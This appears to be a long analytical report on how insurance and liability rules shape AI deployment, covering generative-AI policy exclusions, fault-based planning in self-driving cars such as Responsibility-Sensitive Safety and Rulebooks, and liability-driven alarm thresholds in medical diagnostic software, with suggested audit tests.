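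For AI, the rule for grouping related claims can matter as much as the retention or the limit. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, causing thousands of identical claims. Suppose there are 1,000 claims of $20,000 each. If the policy treats them as separate losses, each falls below the retention and the firm pays the whole $20 million. If it treats them as a single loss, the insurer pays $5 million and the firm pays $15 million. If the firm had released the system to a few sites first and caught the fault after 50 claims, it would have saved $19 million under the first rule and $14.75 million under the second.

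Insurers may ask for higher retentions on AI risks. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, suggests that companies could fund these retentions through a captive, an insurer that the company owns. A captive only moves a loss to another part of the same group, so an auditor should check who owns the insurer before concluding the firm has passed on the risk.

### Conditions and certificates

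When cover depends on a precaution, the firm gains by meeting the condition but not by exceeding it. If a policy requires a person to review every AI decision, a quick click may satisfy it as well as a careful review would, unless the insurer checks.

Many ready-made conditions come from cyber insurance and fit AI badly. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes Erin Kenneally's review of 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. For each incident, Kenneally looked for a standard cybersecurity control that would have prevented or reduced the harm. Kenneally found none in 329 cases (92%), and in the other 28 such controls would have helped only partly. A login check, for example, verifies who is using a system but not whether its answer is right. The 92% figure depends on one person's judgment, and Kenneally runs a company that aims to supply insurers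 with better evidence about AI. Still, an auditor should not treat a passed cyber questionnaire as evidence that an AI system is safe.

Some companies combine certification with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in San Francisco certifies and insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as operating software or moving money. A developer that passes gets a certificate to show customers and access to insurance. Insuring the systems it certifies could make the certifier stricter, because lax approvals would lead to claims. This holds only to the extent that the certifier bears the losses itself, so an auditor should find out who ultimately pays the claims.

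Other insurers compete on convenience. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes Testudo, a start-up with a stand-alone policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI. Testudo promised not to put customers through invasive, time-consuming audits. An insurer that does not inspect systems will find it hard to charge less for safer ones. At first, Testudo also declined to insure the developers who could change the underlying model.

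### The American generative-AI exclusions

Until recently, most commercial policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, so they could pay for AI losses that insurers had not priced. The industry calls this "silent AI". In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in such policies. Rosanes also reports the objection that AIUC profits when insurers worry about this exposure.

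The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of Verisk, drafts standard policy forms for American insurers. From January 2026, insurers could add ISO's optional generative-AI exclusions to general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses carry. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of the main forms.

| Form | Losses it excludes when they arise out of generative AI |
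|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies. A model that only produces a credit score might not, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response. Insurers' own exclusions can be broader. One from Berkley removes coverage for any loss from the actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

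Insurers have filed these exclusions quickly. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted no state filing records in mid-2025 and 4,078 by July 31, 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Only Minnesota had none. One insurer can create dozens of records by filing the same form in many states, and Kenneally points out that a filing allows an insurer to use the exclusion but doesn't require it to. In July, a lawyer told Jergler that actual use might not become clear for some time. Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers were still silent on AI. The exclusions are widely available, but nobody has shown what share of policies contain them.

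An exclusion puts the whole loss back on the firm, which gives it more reason to prevent harm if it has the money to pay. But the phrase "arising out of" requires only some connection with AI, which can be small. A contractor who uses AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Cutting AI's part in the work from half to a tenth may therefore do nothing to restore the firm's cover. The firm gains by removing generative AI entirely, but it also gains by keeping no record of having used it, even though this doesn't make anyone safer.

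These forms matter less for self-driving fleets, since general liability policies normally leave car crashes to motor insurance. They also don't determine coverage in most hiring cases, because discrimination claims usually fall under employment practices insurance. Fenwick reports that several insurers have introduced their own absolute AI exclusions there. Insurers generally classify a claim by what the plaintiff alleges, so the same hiring tool could lead to a discrimination claim under one policy and a software-failure claim under another. An auditor therefore has to read all of the firm's policies together.

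### Insurers that write AI cover in

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some British insurers were moving to explicit AI cover while American insurers concentrated on exclusions. Hiscox rewrote its policy for technology companies in 2025, and Insurance Business' *Hiscox launches first affirmative AI liability cover in UK market* called it the first in the UK to cover AI claims expressly. CFC (2026) announced explicit AI wording in seven of its policies.

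Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) describes two additions to Beazley's cyber cover. The first covers income that a customer loses when it has to shut down an AI system. This makes it cheaper to switch off a faulty system, so the customer may do it sooner. The second covers allegations that a customer's use of AI unintentionally broke regulations, which weakens the customer's reason to check for breaches unless the premium depends on those checks.

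The contrast between countries has exceptions. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required policies to say whether they covered cyber losses, but Insurance Business' *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage* found no equivalent rule for AI. Specialists also sell explicit AI cover. One of them, Armilla, which issues policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, deals only in AI insurance, according to Araullo (2026) in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. Kenneally finds these specialist policies narrow, with limits that are low for the size of the risk. Explicit wording can also reduce cover if the insurer pays only for the situations the policy lists.

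Insurers still have little experience with AI claims. In October 2026 the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. With so few claims, insurers have little basis for telling a good design from a bad one.

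### Do insurers reduce harm, or only claims?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act as private regulators. Like a regulator, an insurer has to estimate harm and judge which precautions are worth requiring. Trout recounts the main examples. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Nuclear insurers inspect power plants and adjust premiums according to an engineering rating. These cases show that insurers can make a technology safer, but not how often they do.

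Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that some insurers had underpriced risks to win customers, or had encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. They also argued that a retention is not a form of regulation, since it is simply the absence of insurance. Trout answers that even a small retention can change behavior out of proportion to its size. Trout also cites Shauhin Talesh's research on employment insurance, which found that insurers mainly coached employers to avoid lawsuits rather than to improve the workplace. Applied to hiring software, the same coaching might produce better records of each rejection without making the rejections fairer.

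Even car insurance, the most favorable case, has a mixed record. Monitored drivers improved by 30%, but Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers bought insurance. Comparisons have found no conclusive difference in accident rates between states where drivers claim from their own insurers and states that rely on lawsuits.

Schwarcz and Wolff base their case on two decades of cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers could not tell how often these attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers relied on questionnaires to assess customers, partly because customers and brokers resisted anything more intrusive, and the questionnaires missed how well a company had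 set up its defenses.

Cyber insurers did not learn which defenses worked. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want that information recorded, in case a plaintiff obtained it. The insurance then helped firms reduce their liability by keeping information that could have reduced harm out of the record. This evidence is strong for cyber insurance but only suggestive for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for car crashes, which insurers may be able to model well because they are visible and frequent.

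Trout takes a position between the two camps, arguing that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. That is more likely with large commercial customers, which can supply good data, and under clear and strict liability rules, which make claims harder to avoid through legal maneuvering. It is less likely when injuries take years to appear, as with asbestos, because premiums cannot adjust in time. Trout expects a real benefit from insuring developers of the most advanced AI against catastrophes, but only if governments require the insurance and design the market carefully. The argument draws on economic theory and other industries, not on a trial with AI developers. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though according to the article AIUC did not fund the research.

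On this evidence, premiums are most likely to make self-driving fleets safer, because insurers can count crashes and a large operator can act on the price. Premiums are less likely to improve medical AI, because a missed tumor may take years to come to light, and by then the hospital may have changed both its software and its insurer. They are least likely to improve hiring software, since rejected applicants seldom file claims and their losses barely affect the premium.

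## Look for fault rules in a self-driving car's planner

A fleet's insurer pays mainly for crashes that someone can blame on the fleet. If that has affected how a self-driving car drives, the effect should show up in the planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next.

Many times a second, a planner predicts how nearby road users will move, generates candidate paths for the car, and scores each path on factors such as progress, comfort and distance from other vehicles. Constraints remove some paths regardless of score, and the car follows the highest-scoring path that remains. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of how planners prepare for emergencies, describes the task as minimizing an objective function while meeting a safety condition at every future moment.

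Fault can affect each step of planning. The planner may predict that other people will obey traffic rules, and so leave no room for those who don't. It may never generate a path that crosses a solid line, even to avoid a crash. The score may penalize a collision that would be the car's fault more than an equally harmful one that wouldn't be. A constraint may remove only the paths that would put the car at fault. Engineers have published detailed versions of both the constraint and the score, which an auditor can use to learn what to look for.

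### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known constraint of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a developer of self-driving technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They describe RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the "Duty of Care" in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care when doing something that could harm others. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, but they don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it.

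RSS starts from five informal rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is poor. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must. Most of the mathematics turns these rules into distances and braking rates.

For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*h*

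where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car;
- *t* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b* is the gentlest braking the rear car may use afterward;
- *h* is the hardest braking it must expect from the front car.

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming it accelerates as hard as it can. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

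Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *h* is 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 meters.

The gap depends heavily on the assumptions. Hasuo's introduction to the method, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), quotes a shorter response time and gentler acceleration from a study of real driving. The table applies those values and some others to the same two cars.

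| Assumptions | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Original values | 43 m |
| Response time 0.3 s and acceleration 2 m/s², as quoted by Hasuo | 34 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 24 m |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 68 m |

A car that follows at 24 meters can be as blameless under its own rule as one that follows at 43. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming other cars can brake very hard covers more of what really happens, but makes driving so defensive that traffic cannot flow normally. They want regulators to set the values. Until then, an auditor should ask the firm who chose them, compare *h* with the braking of real cars, and check whether the firm's own cars can always achieve *b*, including on wet roads.

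### Proper response and responsibility

When the gap falls below *d*, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *h*.

Similar rules cover sideways movement. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS's response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If one car was alongside another and drifted toward it, the drifting car has to stop moving sideways. If the cars were in line and one closed in on the other, the one behind has to brake.

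After a crash, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible. Several of the definitions call the moment the danger began the "blame time". The front car is to blame if it rolls backward down a hill and hits the car behind it, so the rear car is not automatically responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users respond properly and keep to the assumptions.

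Hidden objects make responsibility less clear. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stopped vehicle. The following car may be unable to stop in time. Under RSS, the following car isn't responsible, because it could assume that the leading car was keeping its own safe distance. The leading car behaved badly but wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can blame it.

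Their pedestrian examples show most clearly how fault can differ from harm. A pedestrian stands at a crosswalk facing a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk, so it can keep to a normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out far enough ahead, but it is not responsible for hitting someone who steps out too late for it to brake in time. Similarly, RSS lets the planner assume limits on how fast a child hidden behind a parked car will enter the road, so the car is not responsible for hitting a child who runs out faster. Casey's example of teenagers chasing a ball is similar.

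The last of the five rules reduces this difference by requiring a car to avoid some crashes that would be someone else's fault. But the formal version applies only if a maneuver would prevent the collision completely, get the car out of danger, and respect the car's duties to everyone else. If another car cuts in from the side, and braking would halve the impact speed without preventing the crash, the rule does not require the self-driving car to brake. A planner can still do more than RSS requires, so an auditor has to check how it scores maneuvers in the cases that RSS leaves open.

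RSS also checks the car against every other vehicle separately, which keeps the computation manageable and makes the proof possible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, argue that this lets a car help cause a crash between two others. It might brake repeatedly until the car behind does the same and a third car runs into that one. They translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations, in which failing to refrain from causing an accident is equivalent to causing it. This result covers only actions that guarantee an accident, and repeated braking usually just makes one more likely, so it does not strictly cover their example. The example is still a good test for a planner, because the third car's passengers can be hurt whether or not anyone blames the first car.

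### Rulebooks

In RSS, fault determines what a car must do. nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, built fault into how its planner compares bad outcomes. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule scores possible outcomes by how badly they violate it. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule about harm might measure the energy that a collision transfers to human bodies.

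When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two paths on the highest rule first and moves to the next only if they tie. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, the car will cross the line to avoid an obstacle. Where two rules have no set order, the developers can rank them later. A company could apply one set of rules everywhere and then add local priorities this way.

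To make the planner consider liability, Censi and colleagues split the rule against collisions in two. The higher-ranked rule covers collisions that would be the car's fault, and the lower-ranked one covers those a third party would cause. They tested the effect of this split on the planner of a research car, set up for driving on the left. They gave the software false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, both moving toward the car at 1 m/s. The car was going 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. The score for a collision was the car's expected speed at impact.

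When every collision counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. On these figures, a car that stayed in its lane would be going about 4 m/s at impact, and one more meter of braking room would reduce that to about 3.4 m/s. Giving priority to fault therefore avoided an at-fault collision but made the impact somewhat faster.

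Many people would approve of that choice, since the vehicle in the opposite lane was where it should have been. A preference for blameless collisions can protect both people who follow the rules and the company's money, so this experiment alone cannot distinguish the two motives.

Censi and colleagues say their example fully captures RSS, but the two methods differ when a crash is unavoidable. The Rulebook's lower rule still scores a blameless collision by its speed, so a car that could not avoid one would brake to reduce the impact. RSS's duty to evade does not apply in that case.

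A strict ranking can also lead to a different choice than a calculation of expected liability, because no amount of harm in a blameless crash can outweigh even a slight difference on the at-fault rule above it. Suppose a reckless driver is heading toward an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi can stay in its lane, where the crash would do the driver $2 million of harm, or swerve and do $5,000 of damage to a parked car, for which the firm would be at fault. The crash with the driver would be the driver's fault, but the firm still expects a 5% chance of having to pay $1 million for it, or $50,000 on average. Minimizing expected liability therefore favors swerving, while the strict ranking keeps the robotaxi in its lane.

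| What the planner minimizes | Cost of staying in lane | Cost of swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions first | No fault | At fault | Stay |
| Expected liability | $50,000 | $5,000 | Swerve |
| Expected harm | $2,000,000 | $5,000 | Swerve |

If the chance of having to pay fell to 0.2%, staying would cost the firm only $2,000 on average, and a planner that minimized expected liability would stay in its lane, even though the expected harm would be the same. An auditor who finds a strict fault ranking has therefore found something simpler than the price on each victim that Casey predicted, though it can be just as bad for the victim.

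Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They put human safety at the top and considered most other priorities open to discussion. They thought public regulation, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. They cautioned that their examples might not represent the company's products, so an auditor needs the production ranking for the software version under review.

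### How liability rules change other people's driving

A car that always makes up for other people's mistakes may encourage them to be less careful. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models this possibility as a three-level game. A lawmaker sets the standard of care for each side. A single manufacturer then chooses the quality of its cars' sensors, which represents how carefully the cars drive. Human drivers then decide how careful to be when they meet one of these cars. The manufacturer and the drivers each weigh the cost of precautions against their own share of crash losses, while the lawmaker considers the precaution costs and crash losses of everyone.

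The law divides the loss from a crash by comparing each side's care with its standard:

self-driving car's share = (*S*/*C*) / (*S*/*C* + *s*/*c*)

Here *S* is the standard for the self-driving car and *C* is the care it takes, while *s* and *c* are the same quantities for the human driver. If the standards are equal and the car takes twice as much care as the human driver, the manufacturer pays a third of the loss. If the law then doubles the car's standard, the manufacturer pays half.

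In the main simulation, the manufacturer improved its cars' sensors as self-driving cars spread, until these cars made up about 70% of traffic. Human drivers responded by taking less care around self-driving cars, and were always less careful around them than around other human drivers. Crashes still became less frequent overall. Once self-driving cars made up more than half of traffic, the lawmaker did best by setting a stricter standard for them than for people. When Di and colleagues fixed the car's standard at five times the human one, the cars became very careful and the human drivers took little care throughout.

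In simulations where the manufacturer gave much more weight to the cost of sensors, however, its cars became less careful than human drivers, and the crash rate rose until self-driving cars made up about 40% of traffic. Separate lanes for self-driving cars also raised the crash rate while the cars made up less than about 60% of traffic. The manufacturer no longer had to worry about collisions with people, so it bought cheaper sensors.

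All these numbers depend on cost and crash formulas that Di and colleagues chose. Human drivers in the model always know when they are facing a self-driving car, and the manufacturer always pays its full share of the loss. The model therefore omits victims who never claim, who matter most to the liability ratio. It also treats care as sensor quality, so it can't be used to distinguish a planner that avoids fault from one that avoids harm. A firm might still draw on the model to defend a fault rule, arguing that rescuing careless drivers encourages more carelessness. An auditor should ask the firm for evidence of this, such as a rise in how often drivers cut in front of its cars.

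### Standards and learned planners

RSS has influenced the discussion of technical standards. Hasuo reports that its supporters often promoted it in that work, particularly during the development of IEEE 2846, an engineering standard written by the professional association IEEE. *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (IEEE 2846, 2022) lists a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider. The hardest braking to expect from the car ahead, *h* in the RSS formula, is an assumption of this type.

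The standard is still developing. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026) lists a guide to applying it from April 2025 and an amendment from May 2026 that covers more scenarios and more types of road user. Researchers are also extending RSS, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still explains the method through the duty of care in tort law. But a developer can follow the IEEE standard without using RSS, because the standard covers assumptions about other people's behavior, not who is responsible for a crash. An auditor therefore can't tell from a claim of compliance whether a car's planner treats blameless crashes as less important.

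Many newer planners are harder to inspect. In an end-to-end planner, a neural network learns to turn sensor data into a path, so there may be no line of code that defines a collision or sets the penalty for one. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on running driving software safely, cites several such systems, including Hydra-MDP from 2024 and a 2025 method for scoring candidate paths.

A learned planner can still acquire a fault rule. If developers train it with a score that penalizes only at-fault collisions, training will do little to teach it to avoid other collisions. If it imitates human drivers, it may copy their habits about who gives way. An auditor should ask how the training score defines a collision, and whether the tests used to approve a new version count collisions where the car was not at fault.

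Fault rules may also enter through software that supervises the network. Hasuo describes a design where a complex planner (here, the network) drives most of the time while a simple monitor checks the RSS conditions. When the car is about to violate them, the monitor hands control to a second program that carries out the proper response. The proof then depends on the monitor and the second program and requires proving nothing about the network. An auditor can run the same simulated scenarios with the monitor on and off. If a preference for blameless crashes appears only when the monitor is on, the monitor is the source.

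### Test whether the car avoids fault or harm

In ordinary traffic, avoiding fault and avoiding harm usually lead to the same driving. An auditor therefore needs to test scenarios where the two conflict, most safely in a simulator that runs the production software.

| Scenario | If the planner only avoids fault | If the planner reduces harm |
|---|---|---|
| The car is waiting at a red light. A truck is approaching too fast from behind, and the intersection is clear. | It stays behind the line. | It rolls forward, even though that breaks a traffic rule. |
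| Another car cuts in. Braking cannot prevent the crash but would halve the impact speed. | It has no reason to brake. | It brakes hard. |
| The car can avoid an obstacle by braking gently or hard. Hard braking would make the third car in line hit the second. | It may brake either way. | It brakes gently. |
| Parked vans hide the sidewalk outside a school. | It slows only enough to be blameless if a child runs out. | It slows further if children often run out there. |

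The red light is the simplest case in which a car can prevent a crash that would be someone else's fault, at some disadvantage to itself. RSS would require the car to roll forward if that prevented the crash completely and endangered nobody else. A planner with an absolute rule against entering on red would keep the car where it was. An auditor can then make the escape worse, for example by having the car scrape a curb or jolt its passengers harder, and record when the planner no longer moves the car. Repeating the test with the car at fault for the same collision shows whether the planner would accept a worse escape when the car would be to blame.

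The most informative tests come in pairs that differ only in who would be at fault. A pedestrian facing a red light is less likely to step out than one facing a green light, so a planner designed only to minimize harm might approach the two at different speeds. To remove that difference, both runs should begin with the pedestrian already in the road. Suppose the car is going 14 m/s (about 31 mph) and the pedestrian is 15 meters ahead. After a response time of 0.5 seconds, only 8 meters remain. Braking at 8 m/s² reduces the impact speed to about 8 m/s, while braking at 4 m/s² reduces it only to 11.5 m/s. If the car brakes harder when the pedestrian has the right of way, its planner is responding to fault.

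An auditor should check other explanations before reaching that conclusion. A car that fails to roll away from a truck may have poor rear sensors, so the auditor should check the log to see when the software detected the truck and whether it ever generated a path forward. Because small changes in the starting position can also alter a planner's choice, the auditor should vary the speeds and distances over many runs and compare the averages.

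Even a consistent preference for blameless crashes does not prove that legal costs produced it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an engineering reason for using fault rules. They estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours and that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean repeating the test. Engineers can directly check whether a car kept a safe gap and braked on time, and they can prove what follows if it did. A firm might therefore choose a fault rule even if nobody could sue it.

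Hasuo also gives a commercial reason. Manufacturers risk unexpected liability because nobody knows exactly where their responsibility ends, and RSS offers a clear boundary. Courts do not have to accept this mathematical boundary, however, and a blameless firm may still settle, as General Motors did with the motorcyclist in San Francisco. A firm that wanted only to minimize payments would need more than RSS, which omits a victim's income, a state's cap on damages and the chance of a claim.

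The two motives should leave different evidence. If the firm chose a fault rule because engineers can check it, the rule's values should be based on measured braking and response times, and the planner should still reduce harm from crashes that wouldn't be the car's fault when it can easily do so. If the firm chose the rule to save on claims, the values or rankings are more likely to change after a settlement or a new statute, or to differ between states with similar roads.

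An auditor can test the last possibility by simulating the same crash on the same road and changing only the location the software receives, from North Carolina to neighboring South Carolina. The victim should be slightly careless, because such a victim usually has no claim in North Carolina, which keeps contributory negligence, but does in South Carolina, which uses comparative fault. If the car protects the victim less in North Carolina, and neither state's traffic code explains the difference, legal cost is the most likely reason.

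## Find whose costs set a medical system's alarm threshold

Most diagnostic software estimates the probability that a patient has a disease and raises an alarm if the estimate is above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but sends more healthy people for tests they don't need. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary test, which can be very different for the patient and the hospital.

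### The threshold formula

Suppose a patient has the disease with probability *p*. An alarm is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so raising one costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Staying silent costs *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss (a false negative). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

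This version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) give a longer formula without that assumption, which they credit to Elkan (2001). Both versions need calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of patients with an estimated 2% chance of disease have it. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that calibration matters mainly near the threshold, because an error changes the decision only if it moves a patient across the threshold.

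An auditor can also use the formula backward. A threshold *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, the ratio is nine to one, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains.

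### Two thresholds for the same patients

In this illustrative example, a false alarm does 2 units of harm to a patient and a missed cancer does 100. The threshold that minimizes harm is 2/102, or about 2%. A hospital that considered only its expected liability might instead use costs of 0.5 and 500, because hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary scan, while some patients do sue over a missed cancer. The threshold then falls to 0.5/500.5, or about 0.1%.

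The units of harm and liability can differ in size, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between what a miss and a false alarm cost the same party. If a unit of harm is $1,000 and a unit of liability is $10, a missed cancer costs the patient $100,000 and the hospital $5,000. A false alarm costs the patient $2,000 and the hospital $5. The hospital's liability ratio is therefore 0.05 for a miss and 0.0025 for a false alarm, and this difference distorts the threshold. If both ratios were 0.05, the hospital would choose the 2% threshold even though it paid only a twentieth of the harm.

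Suppose the system screens 100,000 people whose risks are as follows.

| Probability of cancer | People | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 40,000 | 200 |
| 5% | 9,000 | 450 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 300 |

The hospital refers everyone above the threshold for more tests. If those tests are always correct, the two thresholds lead to these results.

| | 2% threshold | 0.1% threshold |
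|---|---|---|
| People referred | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Cancers found | 750 | 950 |
| Cancers missed | 225 | 25 |
| Healthy people referred | 9,250 | 49,050 |
| Harm to patients | $41.0 million | $100.6 million |
| Hospital's expected liability | $1.17 million | $0.37 million |

The lower threshold leads to 40,000 more referrals and finds 200 more cancers, with 199 false alarms for each additional cancer. It saves the hospital about $800,000 and increases the harm to patients by almost $60 million.

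Real claims also tend to be about misses. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a British review of 11 years of claims, in which most of the cases against radiologists alleged a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumor. But *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* cites an estimate that trying to miss fewer than 2% of heart problems in patients with chest pain may harm patients more than it helps them, because of the extra tests.

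### How jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

A doctor usually decides what to do about an alarm, so the hospital's costs also depend on how jurors view doctors who disagree with AI. Real cases are too few to study, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Because these experiments begin with an injured patient who has already sued, they can help estimate the chance that a claim succeeds, but not the chance that a patient makes one.

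*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an early experiment about treatment. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

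Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table shows the average ratings, where higher means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Tobia and colleagues | Tacconelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
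| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants in both studies judged a doctor most harshly for rejecting standard advice. The gap between accepting and rejecting that advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the studies, but two surveys are not enough to establish a trend. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it did not protect the doctor, even though the patient then received standard care.

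Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors at German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. These doctors were more lenient overall, but they too gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected standard advice. They rated accepting unusual advice about as reasonable as accepting standard advice.

Given these results, doctors have a legal reason to accept standard advice and are freer to use their judgment when the advice is unusual. A vendor whose American customers worry about lawsuits might therefore make its software recommend standard treatment, even for patients who would do better on something else. Tobia and colleagues caution that a real jury would normally hear expert witnesses from both sides, which could change the ratings.

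Experiments on missed diagnoses are more relevant to alarm thresholds. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment, published by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the AI. These are the results for the brain bleed.

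| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

When the AI raises an alarm, the radiologist's legally safest response is usually to order another test. An unnecessary test rarely leads to a lawsuit, while overruling a correct alarm makes a lawsuit much harder to defend. When the AI raises no alarm, agreeing with it gives little protection in court unless jurors hear about its error rate, so a radiologist who suspects a bleed still has a legal reason to investigate.

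For a hospital, extra alarms help radiologists find disease but make the remaining misses harder to defend. Suppose that radiologists miss 30 of 100 brain bleeds without alarms, that all 30 patients sue, and that jurors decide as they did in the experiment. The hospital loses 15 cases. If alarms reduce the misses to 22, eight patients are better off, but the hospital can expect to lose 16 or 17 cases because jurors side with the patient 75% of the time. With equal damages in each case, the alarms reduce its payouts only if they prevent more than a third of the misses. Liability can therefore give a hospital reason to raise the alarm threshold as well as to lower it.

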